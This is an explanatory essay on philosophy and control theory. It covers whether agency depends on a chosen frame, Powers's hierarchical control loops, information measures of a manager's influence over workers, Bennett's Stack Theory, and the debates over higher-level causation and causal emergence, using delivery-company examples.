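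Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese for other food, but there are always finer distinctions. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

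### Four choices

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They argue that each of the four conditions depends on a choice that the system doesn't determine. Together, these choices make up a frame.

The most familiar choice is where to draw the boundary. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, we could draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall, or include the heater. The choice affects the causal test. If the heater is outside the boundary, rewiring it changes the consequences of the thermostat's actions. If the heater is inside, rewiring it changes the system itself, and we need another way to find out whether the system adapts.

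Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues accept that if a model leaves out the variable representing a decision, their test may label one of that variable's effects as the decision instead. Suppose we vary the heater before the designers have finished their work. The decision is the designers' if our model includes them, but if it leaves them out, the thermostat's switching changes with the heater and looks like the thermostat's own decision.

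The goal raises a different problem, because we can describe anything as pursuing some goal. Even if a thermostat is broken and always sets the room to 20 degrees, we can say that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. We could also assign a rock the goal of being recognised as a rock. A goal that gives every outcome the same value is compatible with any behaviour. To rule out such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and we can't get one from behaviour alone.

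Finally, whether a system adapts depends on what we count as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold. It adapts if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes to its rule. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that we can describe any policy as adaptive or not, depending on which changes we treat as meaningful.

A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame. They call the argument purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

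The argument has a gap, because even if each condition depends on the frame, whether a system meets all of them may not. A rock might fail at least one condition in every sensible frame, and Mr Jones might meet all four in every frame that includes his garden and his understanding of how lawns work. The conclusion follows only for systems that pass in one sensible frame and fail in another. Abel and colleagues claim this for "many" or "nearly all" systems, depending on the condition.

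The choices also differ in kind. Drawing a boundary mostly means saying which system we are asking about. If one person says that the box on the wall is not an agent and another says that the box together with its designers is, they don't disagree. Choosing a sense of "adaptation" mostly means defining a word, although a definition can leave some cases open, as with the language model. The choice of goal seems the most serious, because two people may agree on the definitions, the system and all of its past behaviour, and still disagree about what it is trying to do.

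### The intentional stance

Dennett's *intentional stance* offers a way to choose a frame. To take this stance towards a system is to predict what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Roughly, Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing these states when doing so helps us predict what the system does. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames on the same principle, preferring the one with the most predictive or explanatory power.

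The principle works well on simple cases if we compare the goal with the best rival explanation. "It wants to reach the bottom" predicts that a rock will roll downhill, but gravity predicts this too, and also predicts the rock's speed. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts what a thermostat does in normal conditions, but so does "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees", and only the second still holds after the heater is rewired. For Mr Jones, the goal is the better explanation, because "he wants green grass" still predicts what he does once he has new turf, when "he turns the sprinkler on every morning" no longer does.

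Maximum entropy goal-directedness is based on Dennett's idea but uses a much weaker rival, a random guess. A working thermostat in an ordinary room therefore gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues mention an alternative by Orseau and colleagues, who calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". This is closer to the comparison we want. But Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

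A deeper difficulty is that the usefulness of attributing goals depends on who is predicting. Someone who could track every particle in Mr Jones's body would gain nothing by supposing that he likes green grass, but someone who has never seen a thermostat might find it very helpful to hear that it wants the room to be warm. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related criticism of approaches based on the intentional stance, that their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. We can reduce the problem by fixing what the predictor knows and how much it can calculate, but those choices are also part of the frame.

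### Relative or arbitrary?

If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour relative to a train travelling at 80, the passenger moves at 85 relative to the track. Velocity depends on the frame, but it is not arbitrary. Once we choose a frame, we can measure the velocity, and a simple rule converts it from one frame to another.

Like velocity, agency is relative to a frame but objective within it. Once we fix the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals, the causal test and the measure of goal-directedness both have definite answers, and we can get them wrong. MacDermott and colleagues remark that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a frame that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He may have plenty in a frame that includes walking around the garden. Both statements are true regardless of anyone's opinion.

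But there is no general rule for converting between frames, only partial results. One is the earlier result that detailed and coarse Cartesian frames agree about control of any statement that both can express exactly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. So if a system steers towards a result next week, and can affect next week only through tomorrow, measuring only tomorrow's result will give at least as high a score.

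Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the comparison with velocity. They argue that if an observer must draw the boundary that makes something an agent, the observer must also be an agent and need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. A genuine agent must therefore define itself. A living cell does so by continually rebuilding its membrane, and it has its own standard of success, because it dies if the rebuilding stops. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

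The regress isn't convincing, because a frame doesn't need an observer. The passenger moves at 85 kilometres an hour relative to the track even if nobody is standing beside it. The point about cells is stronger. It suggests that some systems give us reason to prefer one boundary and one goal over the alternatives. If so, the choice is less free for a bacterium than for a thermostat, whose goal belongs to the people who use it. However, this helps little with a program that plans and adapts but does nothing to maintain itself. It also makes survival the basic standard, although people often act against their own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for psychological and cultural norms that sustain other forms of life, but then we again have to decide which of many norms a given action serves.

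Predictive gain can rank frames only under certain restrictions, because without them a trivial frame gets the highest score. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so a thermostat gets the maximum score for the goal of switching when it does. Scores also grow with the number of decisions, so a thermostat could score higher just because we record it every second instead of every hour.

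We therefore have to decide what we want to predict before we compare frames, leave the system's own actions out of its possible goals, and test the predictions under conditions that the system hasn't met before. Many frames then predict badly, including the one in which the rock wants to look like a rock. The remaining frames may suit different questions. We can best predict what a thermostat will do tonight with a rewired heater by treating it as a device with a fixed rule. If we want to know what next year's model will do, we do better to include the manufacturer and ask what the designers want.

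The atmosphere fails the causal test in almost any frame. Wherever we set its upper edge, and whether we measure the climate by the hour or by the century, it would trap heat in the same way whatever the consequences. It passes if we extend the boundary to include the people who burn fuel, since some of them would burn more if the smoke cooled the planet.

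## How higher-level control depends on the goals given to lower units

Someone who turns a thermostat from 18 to 20 degrees warms the room without touching the heater. The person's control over the temperature depends on the thermostat, whether or not the thermostat is an agent. The person can choose only from the temperatures on the dial, and the room stays at the chosen temperature only if the thermostat keeps it there.

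The control theorist William Powers thought that much of human and animal behaviour works this way. In a 1973 article, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), he describes a hierarchy of control loops in which only the lowest ones drive the muscles directly. A higher loop acts by setting the target of a loop below it.

### The soldier and the helicopter

A control loop senses some quantity and compares it with a target, which Powers calls the reference signal. The difference, or error, drives an output such as muscle force, which changes the quantity until the error is close to zero.

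To find out whether a system controls a quantity, we can disturb the quantity and see whether the system pushes back. Powers imagines a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. If nothing were controlling the arm's position, a sideways force of 1 kilogram would raise the arm by about 30 degrees. Instead it moves by 1 degree, because the soldier's muscles push back almost as hard. In general, if *g*(*d*) is the effect of a disturbance *d* on the quantity, and *h*(*o*) is the effect of the system's output *o*, then

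*g*(*d*) ≈ −*h*(*o*)

Now someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves to follow the helicopter. Powers infers two loops. The arm loop holds the arm at a target angle. The pointing loop keeps the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter at zero.

Suppose the soldier is pointing at the helicopter, 40 degrees to his right, when it flies on to 50 degrees.

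1. The pointing loop senses a gap of 10 degrees. Its target is 0, so it has an error of 10 degrees.
2. It changes the arm loop's target from 40 degrees to 50.
3. The arm loop senses that the arm is 10 degrees short of its new target, and increases the force in the muscles.
4. The arm reaches 50 degrees, and both errors return to 0.

In a real arm these steps overlap, and the pointing loop keeps adjusting the target angle while the arm is moving. The arm loop doesn't resist this movement because the pointing loop has changed its target, but it would resist the same movement if someone else caused it. If someone knocks the arm, the arm loop corrects it before the pointing loop has time to respond, so the higher loop must be the slower of the two.

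Powers moves up the hierarchy by asking why and down it by asking how. The soldier raises his arm in order to point, and perhaps points in order to obey. He raises it by adjusting the force in his muscles, and loops in the spine control that force. Powers puts inherited targets at the top of the hierarchy, for the quantities an organism must regulate to survive.

Engineers build similar hierarchies. IEEE's reference page *Hierarchical Systems* describes *cascade control*, in which an outer loop adjusts the reference signal of an inner one. In a truck with adaptive cruise control, for example, the outer loop could keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead by changing the target speed, and the inner loop could reach that speed by changing the throttle. In some AI systems, a manager learns to set goals for sub-managers, which learn to meet them.

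The higher loop relies on the lower one for information as well as action. According to *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, part of an AI textbook, each layer of a hierarchical controller receives commands from the layer above and percepts from the layer below. Powers also stresses that a loop controls what it senses, which may differ from what is happening. If a truck's speedometer reads 10 per cent too high, a cruise control set to 80 kilometres an hour will register zero error while the truck travels at about 73.

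### The manager's influence in bits

A higher unit that acts only by setting targets can influence outcomes only as far as the lower unit responds to those targets. We can measure this influence as the capacity of the channel from the target to the result. Suppose a manager can assign a worker one of four subgoals. The worker achieves the assigned subgoal with probability *p*, and when the worker fails, the other three outcomes are equally likely.

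If the manager assigns all four equally often, the four outcomes are equally common, and the entropy of the outcome is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know which subgoal the manager assigned, we are still unsure whether the worker succeeded, which accounts for *H*(*p*) bits. If the worker failed, we are also unsure which of the three other outcomes occurred. That is log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty, but it arises only with probability 1 − *p*. So

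capacity = 2 − *H*(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂ 3

| Chance of achieving the assigned subgoal | Manager's influence, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

A worker who succeeds half the time gives the manager only about a tenth of the influence that a perfect worker would. At 25 per cent, the worker does no better than chance, so the assignment makes no difference to the outcome.

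In the last row, the worker never achieves the assigned subgoal. The manager still has some influence, because it can prevent any one of the four outcomes by assigning it as the subgoal, but it can't ensure any of them.

The figures also depend on the assumption about failures. If each of the four subgoals could fail in only one way, and that way was different for each, with misdirected parcels for the north depot always going to the east depot, for example, the manager would have 1.53 bits at 90 per cent instead of 1.37, because predictable mistakes preserve more information about what the manager asked for.

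Each link added to a chain of command reduces the influence of the person at the top. Suppose the manager's instructions go through a supervisor who passes on a wrong subgoal one time in ten, with the mistakes spread evenly among the wrong subgoals, and the worker still fails one time in ten. The manager's influence falls from 1.37 to 1.01 bits, and a second such supervisor reduces it to 0.76 bits.

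Powers's higher loops can avoid much of this loss because they sense the result and keep correcting it. If the manager can see that the first attempt failed and have the worker try once more, the chance of success rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the influence of the manager's original choice rises from 1.37 to 1.90 bits.

Influence also depends on how many subgoals the manager can assign. For *n* subgoals, we replace 2 in the formula with log₂ *n*, and log₂ 3 with log₂(*n* − 1). A worker who accepts any of 16 subgoals but achieves the assigned one only 58 per cent of the time gives the manager 1.38 bits, slightly more than the worker with four subgoals and 90 per cent success. A manager who urgently needs one of those four subgoals achieved should still prefer the more reliable worker.

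### Stack Theory

These calculations take the number of subgoals as given. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) derives a limit on what a higher level can do, based on how much the level below leaves open. His theory concerns *stacks*, in which each layer is the behaviour of the layer beneath it, as an organ is something cells do and software is something hardware does. These layers are levels of description, so a higher layer is not a separate thing that sends messages to a lower one. But Bennett also applies the idea to armies and economies, and we can illustrate it with a driver and a dispatcher.

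Suppose a parcel will arrive in one of four hours. State 1 is nine to ten, state 2 is ten to eleven, state 3 is eleven to noon, and state 4 is noon to one. The driver's arrival time can satisfy any of three predicates:

- *p* = {1, 2}, or "before eleven"
- *q* = {2, 3}, or "between ten and noon"
- *r* = {3, 4}, or "after eleven"

A *vocabulary* is a finite set of such predicates, which Bennett calls programs. It represents the distinctions a particular body or machine can express in its behaviour. A *statement* is any combination of predicates from the vocabulary that can be true together, including the empty combination, which rules nothing out. This example has six statements: the empty one, *p*, *q*, *r*, "*p* and *q*", and "*q* and *r*". "*p* and *r*" is not a statement, because no hour is both before and after eleven.

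A *completion* of a statement is any statement that contains all of its predicates, with or without others. The completions of *q* are *q*, "*p* and *q*", and "*q* and *r*". A statement's *weakness* is its number of completions, so *q* has a weakness of 3. A weaker statement rules out fewer further choices.

Bennett's *policies* are also statements. They constrain what a system does without necessarily determining it. A driver with policy *q* will arrive between ten and noon, but may arrive in either hour.

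The lower policy determines the vocabulary of the next layer. For each completion of the policy, the set of states in which it is true becomes a predicate one layer up. If the policy is *q*, the three completions are true in {2, 3}, {2} and {3}, so the next layer's vocabulary is "ten to noon", "ten to eleven" and "eleven to noon". The next layer can form six statements from these: the empty one, each predicate alone, and "ten to noon" combined with either of the single hours. It can't combine the two single hours, because the parcel arrives only once.

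| Lower policy | Weakness | Statements one layer up | Upper bound, 2 to the power of the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6 | 28 | 64 |
| *q* | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| *p* and *q* | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the driver's policy is "*p* and *q*", the parcel will arrive between ten and eleven. A dispatcher at the next layer can only state this or make the empty statement, so the dispatcher has nothing left to decide about the arrival time.

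### The Law of the Stack

Bennett's theorem generalises the last column of the table. To state it, we need a way to describe what the upper layer is supposed to do. A *task* consists of a set of inputs and a set of correct outputs, all of them statements. A policy is correct for the task if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs. There may be several correct policies, and some may be weaker than others. The *utility* of a task γ is

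ε(γ) = max (|Ext(π)| − |*O*|), taken over all correct policies π

Here Ext(π) is the set of completions of π, and *O* is the set of correct outputs. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Utility therefore measures how many completions the weakest correct policy has beyond those the task requires.

The *Law of the Stack* relates a task at one layer to the policy π′ of the layer below:

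ε(γ) + |*O*| ≤ 2^|Ext(π′)|

The proof takes three steps.

1. The left-hand side is the number of completions of the weakest correct policy in the upper layer. All of these are statements of the upper layer, so there can't be more of them than there are statements.
2. Each statement is a set of predicates from the upper layer's vocabulary. A vocabulary of *k* predicates has 2^*k* subsets, so there are at most 2^*k* statements.
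3. Each completion of the lower policy contributes at most one predicate to the upper vocabulary, so *k* is at most |Ext(π′)|.

For example, if the upper layer needs a policy with 20 completions, the lower policy must have a weakness of at least 5, because 2⁴ is only 16.

Bennett uses the theorem to argue that living things adapt more efficiently than today's computers. He defines intelligence as how few examples and how little energy a system needs to adapt. A living thing can adapt at every scale, from cells to organs to the whole organism, but a computer adapts mostly in its software, and its chip's instruction set stays fixed. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also draws lessons for AI from coordination across levels in living things, but one of its five principles is that organisms exploit physical constraints, so limits at a lower level can sometimes help.

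### How much the theorem shows

The theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for having many options at the upper layer. For example, the driver's vocabulary could instead consist of four predicates: {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. If the policy is {2}, the parcel will arrive between ten and eleven. The other three predicates are all true in that hour, so we can add any combination of them without contradiction. The policy therefore has 8 completions, and the bound on the upper layer is 2⁸ = 256. But all 8 completions are true only in state 2, so they produce a single predicate in the upper layer, which has only 2 statements. By Bennett's measure, this policy is weaker than "no constraint" was in the first example, even though it fixes the hour.

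Bennett accepts that weakness depends on the vocabulary and regards this as a strength, because different bodies can make different distinctions. But the example shows that when two systems have different vocabularies, we can't safely conclude that the one with the higher weakness leaves more possibilities open.

The bound is also loose, and much of its size comes from counting statements with the same meaning separately. With no constraint on the driver, the upper layer has 28 statements, but "ten to noon and ten to eleven" is true in exactly the same hour as "ten to eleven". If we count each meaning once, the 28, 6 and 2 statements in the table become 6, 4 and 2.

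Bennett proves that every statement in a higher layer has an equivalent in the lower one. By the same reasoning, every higher-layer statement except the empty one is true in the same states as some completion of the lower policy. The number of distinct meanings in the higher layer is therefore at most the number of completions of the lower policy plus one, which gives 7, 4 and 2 in the three cases. This bound is close to the true numbers and grows much more slowly than the exponential bound. It also supports Bennett's main point more directly, since a higher layer can't select an outcome that the lower policy has ruled out.

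The theorem counts options whether or not they serve a goal. A driver who becomes willing to arrive at midnight may add options that no customer would want. Bennett argues separately that options are valuable because, when several policies fit everything a system has observed, the weakest is the most likely to remain correct in new situations. If we know only that a lawyer's fee was at least five dollars, it is safer to assume just that than to assume that it was at least six. Bennett cites experiments in which a system that preferred weaker policies did 110 to 500 per cent better than one that preferred simpler policies. Those results concern learning, and the Law of the Stack doesn't depend on them.

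The comparison with computers also needs a further step, because the theorem limits the upper layer by how permissive the lower policy is, not by whether that policy can change. A chip's fixed instruction set lets it run an enormous range of programs, while a lower layer that adapts constantly could leave fewer options open at any given moment. Bennett would reply that a fixed layer can't adjust to new circumstances and that working through it can waste energy. For example, a program in Python is often slower than one in C because an interpreter has to run it. These are reasonable arguments for adaptable hardware, but the counting proof doesn't establish them. Bennett proposes testing the idea by comparing systems that differ only in which layers can adapt.

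### When the parts have no policy in common

A whole with several parts needs a policy that suits all of them at once. If two cells form an organ, Bennett represents each cell by the set of policies that are correct for it, and the organ by the overlap:

Π(organ) = Π(cell 1) ∩ Π(cell 2)

If the overlap contains at least one policy, the cells can serve a common goal, and Bennett says they have a *collective identity*. The cells need not behave identically, because a policy constrains the whole system and each cell may play a different part in satisfying it. The more policies each cell could follow, the more likely they are to share one.

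In the delivery company, suppose the drivers, the warehouse and the customer desk have to agree on an hour for loading the trucks.

| Part of the company | Hours that suit it | Hours left after a ban on loading at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 |
| Warehouse | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Customer desk | 8, 9, 10 | 9, 10 |

At first, eight o'clock suits all three parts. Then the company bans loading at that hour because of the noise. Each part still has two workable hours, but no hour suits all three. In Bennett's terms, the system is now *over-constrained*.

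Some groups of parts can still cooperate. The drivers and the warehouse could load at seven, or the warehouse and the customer desk could agree on nine. Bennett uses the term *splinter* for any group whose remaining policies overlap, including a single part with at least one workable policy. He proves that in an over-constrained system, every policy violates the constraints of at least one part. Such a system can continue to function only through a splinter.

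Bennett compares this to cancer, which some biologists describe as a loss of collective identity. On their view, cells that lose contact with the body's signals fall back on more primitive behaviour and pursue goals of their own. He concludes that overly strict control from above can cause the breakdown it was meant to prevent. He therefore recommends removing every constraint that a system's purpose doesn't require, though he admits that deciding what the purpose requires is a value judgement.

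The proof supports only part of this comparison. It shows that the parts can't all meet their constraints at once, but not that they will start to compete. The company might stop loading trucks until someone lifts the ban. The proof also doesn't show that constraints from above are the usual cause, since the overlap would also have vanished if the warehouse had changed its hours. It does imply that relaxing a constraint never makes an existing overlap disappear, because that can only add policies to each part's set.

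Relaxing constraints may still leave the whole doing something nobody wanted. Bennett gives the example of an *organoid*, a collection of lab-grown cells, which researchers connected to a computer and trained to play the video game Pong. He suggests that the designers of such a system start with some constraints, observe what the cells do together, tighten or relax the constraints, and repeat. The cells have no common policy if the constraints are too tight, and may never play the game as intended if they are too loose.

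Powers and two colleagues had described a related failure in a 1960 paper, also reprinted in *Living Control Systems*. Suppose two higher loops both set the target of the same lower loop but require different values. Any change that reduces the error in one increases the error in the other. Both increase their output, often until they reach their limits, and the lower loop settles at a compromise between the two values. If one manager wants a truck to travel at 60 kilometres an hour to save fuel and another wants 80 to save time, the driver may hold it steadily at 70.

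Powers and his colleagues demonstrated such conflicts with their hands. One person puts two forefingers together and moves them in a simple pattern, while another follows them with one finger. The first person then separates the forefingers and moves them differently. The follower's finger commonly settles on a compromise position between them. Some followers manage to track one finger and ignore the other, but they find it difficult.

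The two responses correspond to different outcomes for an over-constrained organisation. Someone who follows one finger drops a demand, as a splinter does, while stopping in between produces a stalemate, which Bennett's account doesn't predict. The lower loop still works perfectly, but the higher loops have lost their influence because neither can change the target any further. An observer who saw only the steady truck might think everything was under control.

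Chin and colleagues hold that control depends on both kinds of agreement. The goals of subsystems must fit the goals of the whole (*vertical alignment*) and, where the subsystems overlap, must also fit one another (*horizontal alignment*). The ban on loading at eight served the company's wish to avoid noise but left its departments without a common hour. Each department could comply with the ban separately, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

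### Reliable and redirectable

Stack Theory and the calculation with four subgoals seem to lead to opposite recommendations. In the calculation, the manager's influence grows as the worker's result becomes more certain, but in Stack Theory, a lower policy that makes the result certain leaves the higher layer nothing to choose.

The conflict disappears if we distinguish the worker's standing policy from what the worker does after receiving an assignment. In Powers's example, the arm loop's standing policy is to hold the arm at whatever angle the current target specifies. Because the policy doesn't fix the angle, the pointing loop can use the arm loop to follow a helicopter anywhere in the soldier's reach. Once the pointing loop has set a target, the arm loop holds the arm very close to it.

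The same applies to the driver in the worked example. Before the dispatcher chooses an hour, the driver's policy should be as weak as possible, with 6 completions. If the dispatcher then asks for ten to eleven, the policy should become "*p* and *q*", which has only 1 completion. A driver who had already committed to that hour would also arrive on time in this case, but couldn't meet a request for delivery at noon.

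Extending the earlier illustration to other workers shows what each requirement contributes:

| Worker | Subgoals the manager can assign | Chance of achieving the assigned one | Manager's influence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does the same job | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts any of four jobs but ignores the choice | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| Has a few jobs and is reliable | 4 | 90% | 1.37 |
| Has many jobs and is reliable | 16 | 90% | 3.14 |

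The manager has no influence through either worker, even though the first is perfectly reliable and the second appears perfectly flexible. A manager needs workers who can take on many different goals and reliably achieve whichever one they are assigned. Chin and colleagues include both requirements when they define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that an agent must be able to change its goals later, and that a goal doesn't count if it would come about anyway, so the manager doesn't control whether the first worker's job gets done, even though it may get done every day.

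Reliability depends on leaving the lower unit free to vary its methods. Powers points out that a rat trained to press a lever moves right if it starts on the left and left if it starts on the right. It achieves the same result each time because it varies its movements. An experimenter who insisted on identical movements would usually get a different result.

Bennett's human example is *mission command*, a military practice in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and a few limits, then let units decide how to carry it out. He describes Nordbat 2, a joint peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s, whose units departed from convention to suit local conditions. In his account, they were substantially more effective than the Dutch forces in the same region, who followed rules more closely. Bennett offers this as an illustration, not as evidence for the theorem, and two forces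 in a war differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a fair test.

Chin and colleagues use the cybernetic term *requisite variety* for having enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way of a goal. Suppose a dispatcher can choose any of four delivery hours. Two roads lead to the customer, and each is closed on one morning in ten, independently of the other. If the dispatcher chooses both the hour and the road, without knowing about closures in advance, the driver arrives in the right hour 90 per cent of the time. If the driver chooses the road after hearing the morning's traffic report, this rises to 99 per cent. If failures are spread evenly over the other hours, giving up the choice of road increases the dispatcher's influence over the time of arrival from 1.37 to 1.90 bits.

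## Whether a higher level influences anything its parts do not

The delivery firm's policy of trying again when nobody is home consists of what individual drivers do, so it is hard to see how the policy itself could influence anything. Suppose the first attempt to deliver a parcel fails, and a driver, Imani, goes back in the afternoon and hands it over. It may seem that Imani delivered the parcel and the policy added nothing.

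### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this reasoning as an argument about minds and brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a physical cause and a distinct mental one. The argument applies to the firm as follows.

1. The policy *supervenes* on what individuals do, which means that it could not have been different unless some individual had done something different.
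2. The policy is not identical to any particular set of acts, because other people could have carried it out.
3. Every effect of the policy already has a sufficient cause in what individuals do.
4. If what individuals do is sufficient for an effect, then nothing distinct that supervenes on it also causes that effect, because effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
5. Therefore, the policy causes nothing.

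Some effects have two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once, but it would be strange if every delivery did. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) summarises the worry that causal power at two scales at once would be twice as much as is needed.

One answer is that the policy is just the acts of the staff, so it causes whatever they cause but has no influence of its own.

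If the argument works, it seems to apply to individuals too. What Imani does supervenes on what her cells do, and what they do supervenes on what their molecules do. By the same reasoning, Imani causes nothing either, and only the lowest level of physics has any influence. Someone who thinks that drivers have influence but firms do not needs a different argument.

### What makes the difference

The usual reply is that a sufficient cause may not be the right one. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but calling it the cause would be misleading, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Yablo says a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, and here the proportional cause is that the target was red.

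List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into an exact test. One property makes a difference to another if

- in the most similar situations where the first is present, the second is present too, and
- in the most similar situations where the first is absent, the second is absent too.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient takes 150 and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because 100 would not have worked. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because 200 would have worked. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

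The test fits the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which a cause is, roughly, something we could change in order to change the effect. Woodward applied this account to research by Richard Andersen's team at Caltech, who recorded neurons in monkeys about to reach for one of eight targets. The team's program used average firing rates to predict the target with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different patterns of individual firing produce the same average rate. If a slightly different pattern would have realised the same intention and led to the same reach, then the intention made the difference, rather than the exact pattern.

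The same goes for the parcel. If Imani had not gone back, her colleague Tom would have, and the parcel would still have arrived. So it made a difference that a driver went back, as the policy requires, but not that the driver was Imani. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one. It occurs if and only if

- the higher-level property makes a difference to the effect, and
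- the effect still occurs in some of the most similar situations where the higher-level property is present but what actually realised it is absent.

In *upwards exclusion*, the reverse case, the lower-level property makes a difference but the higher-level one does not. This can happen because another way of realising the higher-level property would not have produced the effect, or because the effect would have occurred without the higher-level property. For example, if no driver had returned, the customer would have fetched the parcel from the depot.

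| Situation | Did it matter that a driver went back? | Did it matter that it was Imani? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom would have gone instead, and could have delivered the parcel | Yes | No |
| Only Imani knows the code for the gate, and the rota could easily have sent Tom | No | Yes |
| Only Imani knows the code, and the rota always sends her unless she is ill, when it sends Tom | Yes | Yes |

In the last row both levels make a difference, so the exclusion principle fails even when "cause" means "difference-maker". List and Menzies conclude that whether one level excludes another depends on the system, and that analysing the concept of causation cannot settle it. They think the pattern in the top row is typical of the sciences above physics, where we normally expect causal claims to hold however the higher-level property is realised.

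The answers depend on which situations count as most similar. If nobody could have replaced Imani on Tuesday, there would have been no second attempt without her, and both answers in the top row would be "yes". Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, builds a rival theory from Yablo's work and questions whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

Kim's more basic objection is that causing something means producing it, which takes more than making a difference. Imani's hands, not the policy, carried the parcel up the path. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. Production can't just be sufficiency, since a man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but not because of the pill. Whatever production turns out to be, influence requires only dependence, and difference-making is a kind of dependence.

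There is a better reason to doubt that the policy has extra influence. The top row compares "a driver went back" with "Imani went back", but "Imani went back" is only one value of the variable "who went back", which can be Imani, Tom or nobody. Changing this variable from Imani to nobody would have kept the parcel from arriving. Anyone who could set it could therefore do everything that someone who decides only *whether* a driver goes back could do. List and Menzies regard causation as a relation between variables, and use properties that are either present or absent to keep the analysis manageable. They show that the policy explains the delivery better than the choice of Imani does, but they don't give an outcome that depends on the policy and not on who went back.

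### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that a higher level can have more causal power than the level it supervenes on, and that we can measure the surplus in bits. Their paper is the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016).

Their measure is *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter sets and the state that follows.

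*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and state 4 always leads to itself. The system behaves like a parcel that is either in one of three vans or on a shelf. Every night the staff shuffle the vans' loads at random, but they never touch the shelf.

If we start the parcel in each of the four places equally often, it is also equally likely to be in each of them the next day, so the entropy of its next position is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know where it started, we are uncertain only if it started in a van, which happens three times in four. In that case there are three equally likely positions. So

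effective information = 2 − ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

Now we group the three vans and record only whether the parcel is in a van or on the shelf. The parcel never moves between the vans and the shelf, so its current group determines its next one. If we start it in each group equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than when we recorded each van separately. Hoel and his co-authors call such a gain *causal emergence*.

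To explain the gain, they split effective information into two factors:

effective information = log₂ *n* × effectiveness

Here *n* is the number of states. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1, and is highest when every state leads to a single next state that no other state leads to. Grouping the vans lowers log₂ *n* from 2 to 1, but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Grouping can also raise effective information when there is no randomness to remove. In one such network of six logic gates, many states lead to the same next state. Grouping the gates in pairs removes this overlap and raises effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

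The 2013 paper accepts both supervenience and Kim's ban on counting causes twice, but concludes that if causation is strongest at the higher level, we should exclude the lower level rather than the higher one.

### An uneven comparison

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in an ironically titled blog post in June 2017, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In his example of eight states, the first seven lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. Effective information is about 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit once we group the first seven. He argues that the gain is a matter of normalisation, because the two figures come from different experiments.

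The vans show what goes wrong. Choosing each of the four places equally often puts the parcel in a van 75 per cent of the time. Choosing each group equally often puts it in a van only 50 per cent of the time. If we run the same experiment at both levels, the difference disappears:

| How often the parcel starts in each place | Information with four places | Information with two groups |
|---|---|---|
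| ¼ in each van, ¼ on the shelf | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙ in each van, ½ on the shelf | 1 bit | 1 bit |

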